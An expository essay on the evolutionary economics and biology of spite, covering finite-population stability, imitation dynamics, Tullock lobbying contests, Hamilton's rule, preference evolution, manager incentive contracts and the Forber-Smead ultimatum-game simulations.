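Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few individuals who do something else won't do better and spread. The usual definition assumes an infinite population, where a single deviant has no noticeable effect on everyone else's average payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to small populations, where a single deviant does affect that average. There, a deviant fails to spread only if he earns less than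 the others earn after he deviates. Earning less than he would have by conforming isn't enough to stop him from spreading.

Suppose there are N firms, which meet in random pairs. One of them sells m and the rest sell s. Write π(m, s) for what a firm earns by selling m against a rival who sells s. The deviant earns π(m, s). Each of the other N − 1 firms has a 1 in (N − 1) chance of meeting the deviant, so on average they earn

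[π(s, m) + (N − 2)π(s, s)] / (N − 1)

The deviant can't change π(s, s), so the output that puts it furthest ahead is the one that maximises

π(m, s) − π(s, m) / (N − 1)

This is the payoff formula with a spite weight θ of 1/(N − 1). In the water market, the stable output is 12/(3 − θ):

| Number of firms | θ | Stable output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | $0 | $0 |
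| 4 | 0.33 | 4.5 | $3 | $13.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.15 | $3.69 | $15.34 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.01 | $3.97 | $15.95 |

The effect fades as the population grows because a firm that harms one rival also helps all the other firms, which then face a weaker competitor for survival. With two firms, there are no others to help. With 100, the harm lowers the average payoff of the firm's 99 competitors by only about 1 per cent of the victim's loss.

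If all the firms sell in one market instead of in pairs, selection leads to a price of zero however many firms there are. But the selfish price, 12/(n + 1) for n firms, falls towards zero as n grows, so the difference between the two prices still disappears.

The same reasoning applies to the game in which a player can pay $1 to destroy $5 of a stranger's money. People who burn money will do better than people who don't only if 5/(N − 1) is more than 1, so the population N must be five or fewer. In a band of 50 people, selection would favour paying only about two cents to destroy a dollar. That is too little to explain the people who pay 20 cents in experiments, unless their ancestors competed in much smaller groups. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), which models the ultimatum game, also finds that under strong selection, spite is less common in a population of 100 than in one of 10 or 20.

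### Copying whoever did best

Vega-Redondo (1997) showed in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that the price also falls this way, without bankruptcies, if firms copy one another. "Walrasian," after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, means that the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

In this model, a firm copies whichever firm earned the most in the last round. Not every firm adjusts each time, and firms occasionally make mistakes. Suppose both water firms sell 4, and one sells 5 by mistake. It earns $15 and its rival $12, so the rival copies it, and then they earn $10 each. If one later sells 6 by mistake, it earns $6 and the other $5, so the other copies it and both earn nothing. A firm that then slips back to 5 earns $5 while its rival earns $6, so it soon returns to 6. With even a small production cost, a firm that went above 6 would lose more than its rival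 and come back down.

Copying the leader seems sensible to a firm that doesn't know how the price is determined, because it overlooks that the price will fall further once both firms sell more. Its choice also depends on which firms it compares itself with. If it looked at similar firms in other towns, where both firms in each town were still selling 4, it would see that selling 4 earned $16 and selling 5 earned $15, and it would not change its output.

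Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to a wider class of games, including ones where people share a resource such as a fishing ground. When people copy whoever has the biggest catch, they overfish. In this case no customer gains from the competition, and everyone ends up with fewer fish.

*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that the theory fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose firm A still produces at no cost but firm B pays 10 cents a bottle, and both sell 6. If A cuts its output to 5.95, the price rises to 5 cents. A earns about 30 cents and B loses 30 cents, so B copies A's lower output. Small steps like this can take the two firms to any common output, so the model no longer predicts a particular price.

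Apesteguia and colleagues then ran experiments to see whether real people were as sensitive to this as the theory predicts. They weren't, and the competitive price still predicted the results well. This suggests that something less fragile than the exact copying rule pushes people towards high output, though it doesn't show that they want to hurt their rivals. Other experiments have also found very competitive markets when subjects could see one another's output and profit but not the formula behind the price. Most of these lasted only about 50 rounds. Two firms that both sold 3 would earn $18 each, so players who had longer to learn might discover that they could earn more by producing less.

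People don't always copy top earners more than they copy the majority. Watson and colleagues told participants that either the highest earner or most people had acted spitefully, by paying to reduce a partner's score, or altruistically. Participants who heard about spite were less generous than those who heard about altruism, but it made no difference whether the example came from the top earner or the majority.

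### Spending more than the prize is worth

Overproduction by sellers benefits buyers, but similar competition in a contest can waste money. Gordon Tullock modelled lobbying in 1980 as a contest where a company's chance of winning depends on its share of the spending. Suppose two companies want a licence worth $100. If one spends x and the other y, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The number r measures how much spending affects the chance of winning. A company that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely as the rival to win if r is 1, and about 2.8 times as likely if r is 1.5.

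With r at 1, selfish companies spend $25 each and gain $25 on average. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied Schaffer's condition and found that the stable amount is higher. Here it is $50 each, and the companies gain nothing on average. If one of them cut its spending to $40, it would gain $4.44 on average, but its rival would gain $5.56.

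When r is 1.5, the stable amount is $75 each, so the two companies together spend $150 to win a licence worth $100, and each loses $25 on average. A company that stopped lobbying would be $25 better off, because it would lose nothing. But its rival would then win the licence for certain and gain $25, so the company that quit would end up $25 behind.

In general, n contestants for a prize of V spend rV in total under Schaffer's condition, compared with rV(n − 1)/n in the selfish equilibrium. With r at 1 and a prize of $100, ten selfish contestants already spend $90, so selection adds only $10. In this version, total spending exceeds the prize only if r is above 1. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) found that this can also happen at lower values of r when companies choose how likely they are to enter.

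Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that people wouldn't keep copying a strategy that loses them money. The objection is strong for lobbyists, who can see their losses and stay out of the contest, but weaker for animals and for firms whose survival depends on how they perform relative to their rivals.

Leininger, who helped derive the result, later questioned whether it should count as overspending in *Is it really Overdissipation?* (2019). He points out that in nature the winner's prize usually comes out of what the losers would have had. If the loser of the $100 contest also had to hand over $100, the gap between winning and losing would be $200, and selfish contestants would choose exactly the amounts that Schaffer's condition gives. Spending $150 would then be less than what was at stake. This makes sense for two birds fighting over the only nesting site.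 But a company that fails to get a new licence doesn't have to pay for its rival's, so "overspending" seems the right word for lobbying.

### Spite in nature

Hamilton, whose table puts spite in the corner where both sides lose, asked in 1970 how such behaviour could evolve. His explanation starts from altruism. A gene that makes an animal pay a cost c to give another animal a benefit b will spread if

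Rb > c

Here R is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the other animal is to carry the gene than an average member of the population. A gene that makes its carrier pay c to do harm h will spread if

−Rh > c

Spite can evolve only when R is negative, which means the victim is less likely than average to carry the gene. The harm then falls mostly on copies of other genes, and the carriers' share of the next generation rises. In a population of N, the average includes the animal itself, so the others carry its genes slightly less often than average. Their average relatedness to it is −1/(N − 1), and putting this into Hamilton's rule gives the same condition as the spite weight in the water market.

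Watson and colleagues call clear cases of spite in animals "extraordinarily rare". One reason is that an act that looks spiteful often benefits the animal later. When a male lion kills cubs he didn't father, their mother becomes fertile again sooner and he may mate with her. Researchers would have to rule out every such benefit over the lion's lifetime to show that the killing was spite.

Harming strangers is also rarely the best way to help relatives. An animal can usually recognise its mother or siblings, but it has much more trouble picking out the members of its species that are less related to it than average. Most members are close to average, so they are not worth harming. Victims may also fight back. One of the few good candidates for evolved spite is a kind of parasitic wasp whose larvae grow inside a caterpillar. Some of the larvae are sterile soldiers that kill less closely related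 larvae, which leaves more food for their own siblings.

Some animals do give up food to harm others. In experiments that Watson and colleagues describe, chimpanzees mostly took away a partner's food when the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys took it away whenever the partner had more, however the partner had got it. The capuchins' behaviour looks like envy, but it isn't evidence of spite in Hamilton's sense, because we can't tell from a small loss of food in a laboratory how many offspring they will have.

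### When it pays to be known as spiteful

In the models so far, selection acts directly on what people do, but it might instead act on their preferences. People would then choose whatever suits their preferences, and the preferences whose holders earned the most money would spread.

Suppose everyone knows that the owner of water firm A has a θ of 1. He will sell 6 whatever B sells. Firm B's selfish owner does best by selling (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The price is $3, so A earns $18 and B earns $9. Two selfish owners would earn $16 each. The spiteful owner earns more than a selfish one would in his place, even though he isn't trying to maximise his profit, because his rival sells less. Like the vengeful orchard owner, he gains only if others know what he is like.

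If B's owner can't tell what A's owner is like, he assumes that A is an ordinary firm, so B sells 4. A still sells 6, and earns only $12. But with milder spite, a θ of 0.05, A earns $16.25 when B's owner recognises the spite and $15.99 when he doesn't, so mild spite beats selfishness if the chance of recognition is above about 4 per cent. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) gives a method for predicting which preferences survive, and it also works when people see one another's preferences imperfectly.

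Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, found two broad classes of game in which people who care about relative as well as absolute payoffs earn more than selfish people playing against them. In one, when a player does more, the others' best response is to do less, as in the water market. In the other, their best response is to move in the same direction, as when cafés compete on price.

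A spiteful seller can earn more than its rivals and still earn less than it would have by being selfish. Suppose two cafés have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. Selfish owners charge $4 and earn $32 each. If one owner has a θ of 1, he charges $3, and his selfish rival replies with $3.75. He then earns $29.25 and she earns $28.13, both less than $32.

Whether his preferences spread depends on which cafés he has to out-earn. If these are the only two, they spread, because he earns more than his rival. If there are thousands of pairs, the average selfish café still earns about $32, which is more than he does, so spiteful owners will die out. The spiteful water seller's preferences would spread in either case, because he earns more than the $16 that selfish firms get when they meet each other.

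The advantage also fails in some games. In an example from Koçkesen and colleagues, two players can each yield or push ahead. They get 10 each if both yield and 1 each if both push. If only one pushes, he gets 15 and the other gets 5. Suppose a selfish player pushes because he expects the other to yield. A player with a θ of 0.2 values yielding at 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 2 and pushing at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so he yields and gets a third of what his rival gets. For games like the water market, Koçkesen and colleagues rule this out by requiring that selfish players have no lopsided equilibrium of this kind.

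*The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* (Hehenkamp, 2006) extended the analysis to more games, including two-player lobbying contests. In the contest for a $100 licence with r at 1, a company with a θ of 1 spends about $44 and a selfish rival spends $22. On average, the spiteful company gains $22 and the selfish one gains $11. If both were selfish, each would gain $25.

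Spite can spread even when it is aimed only at selfish people. Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, found that people who weight the payoffs of selfish people negatively and those of sufficiently altruistic people positively can invade a selfish population in a class of games. These preferences resemble the ones Levine used to explain ultimatum games, and they don't imply that people would harm a stranger who seemed kind.

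### Paying a manager to beat the competition

A selfish owner can get the advantage of spite without feeling any by hiring someone else to set output. John Vickers showed this in 1984, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied similar contracts in 1987. Koçkesen and colleagues showed that the result doesn't depend on the linear demand that the earlier papers assumed.

Suppose the owner of firm A pays her manager a small share of the firm's profit minus a third of firm B's. The manager cares only about his pay, but he acts as if he had a θ of one third. If B's owner pays for profit alone, A's manager sells 4.8 and B's sells 3.6. A's profit, before the manager's pay, rises from $16 to $17.28. These are the profits of both firms, with A's first:

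| | B pays its manager for profit only | B pays its manager for beating A |
|---|---|---|
| A pays its manager for profit only | $16, $16 | $12.96, $17.28 |
| A pays its manager for beating B | $17.28, $12.96 | $13.50, $13.50 |

Each owner does better by paying her manager for relative profit, whatever the other owner does. When both do so, each firm sells 4.5 units and earns $13.50, less than if neither did. If both owners can choose any weight, the equilibrium is a weight of a third, since neither gains by changing hers alone. An economist who saw only the outputs would estimate that both managers were spiteful, although nobody in either firm dislikes anyone.

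Owners may also write such contracts to protect managers from events they can't control, such as a drought that cuts profits across the whole industry. A manager paid on profit alone would suffer for the drought, but basing pay partly on relative profit prevents this. Koçkesen and colleagues point out that the contract may then give the firm an advantage over its rivals that the owner hadn't planned.

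The owner gains only if the other firm knows about the contract and believes that it won't change. If the contract is secret, B sells what it would have sold anyway, and A's owner has paid her manager to sell too much. She would do better to pay for profit alone. Even when rivals know the contract and believe it is fixed, café owners who compete on price would lose by paying managers to beat their rivals. They would rather have managers who kept prices up.

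### Who meets whom

If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, spiteful people get no benefit from others backing down. In a large population where people meet at random, selfishness then does best. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that this changes if people tend to meet others like themselves, because they are relatives, say, or grew up in the same place. The preferences that survive are then partly moral. Someone with these preferences maximises

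(1 − κ) × what he gets from his action + κ × what he would get if the other person did the same

The weight κ (kappa) equals the degree to which people meet others of their own type. When κ is zero, the formula describes homo economicus. In the water market, each firm's stable output is 12/(3 + κ). At κ = 1, each firm sells 3, which maximizes their joint profit.

This has the same form as the stable output in a small population, 12/(3 − θ), with the sign reversed. An individual in a small population can't meet himself, so he meets his own kind slightly less often than he would if he drew partners from everyone, including himself. That pushes output up towards spite, while meeting relatives and neighbours pushes it down. In the large populations that Alger and Weibull study, κ can't be negative because a rare type hardly ever meets its own kind and can't do so any less, so spite can't become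 established there.

### Can spite make offers fairer?

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, studied what happens to the ultimatum game when people meet different types more often than chance would suggest. In their simplified game, a proposer either splits the money evenly or keeps 90 per cent. A responder either accepts any offer or refuses the unfair one. Everyone plays each role equally often, so there are four types:

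- Selfish players make unfair offers and accept anything.
- Spiteful players make unfair offers and refuse them.
- Easy-going players make fair offers and accept anything.
- Fair-minded players make fair offers and refuse unfair ones.

With $10 to divide, a spiteful responder who refuses an unfair offer gives up $1 and costs the proposer $9. Refusing puts him ahead of selfish players if he meets them often enough. Forber and Smead show that he can invade a selfish population when the extra chance of meeting a different type is above 1/9. Refusing a fair offer would cost him as much as the proposer, so he would gain no advantage. Easy-going players, who make fair offers, can therefore survive alongside spiteful ones.

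Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulated populations with random starting mixtures for each extra chance of meeting a different type:

| Extra chance of meeting a different type | All selfish | Easy-going and fair-minded | Spiteful and easy-going | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

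Fair offers are most common when extra mixing is 0.15. Above that level they decline, because the spiteful players' share of the mixed population rises from about 54 to 74 per cent. Extra mixing makes a bigger difference if one newborn in a thousand is of a random type. In that case, about 47 per cent of offers are fair when extra mixing is 0.15. Without extra mixing, almost nobody makes fair offers in the long run, because easy-going players gradually outnumber fair-minded ones until too few people refuse unfair offers to keep selfish players out.

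The fairness is only partial, and it comes with many refused offers. It also doesn't depend on punishment, since unfair offers are common in the mixed population and nobody expects better.

The weakest part of the model is the fixed chance of meeting a different type. At 0.15, at least 15 per cent of selfish players' encounters are with other types, however rare those types are. A single spiteful player among 1,000 people would have to play about 150 times as often as each of the others. Forber and Smead acknowledge that the chance may vary with how common each type is, and leave this for later research. They suggest that small groups could produce the effect, since a group of N creates an extra chance of 1/(N − 1), but this exceeds 1/9 only in groups of nine or fewer.

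The model also implies that people who refuse unfair offers should often make unfair offers themselves. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe found two types of people who refuse such offers, and only one fits this prediction, because the other is generous.
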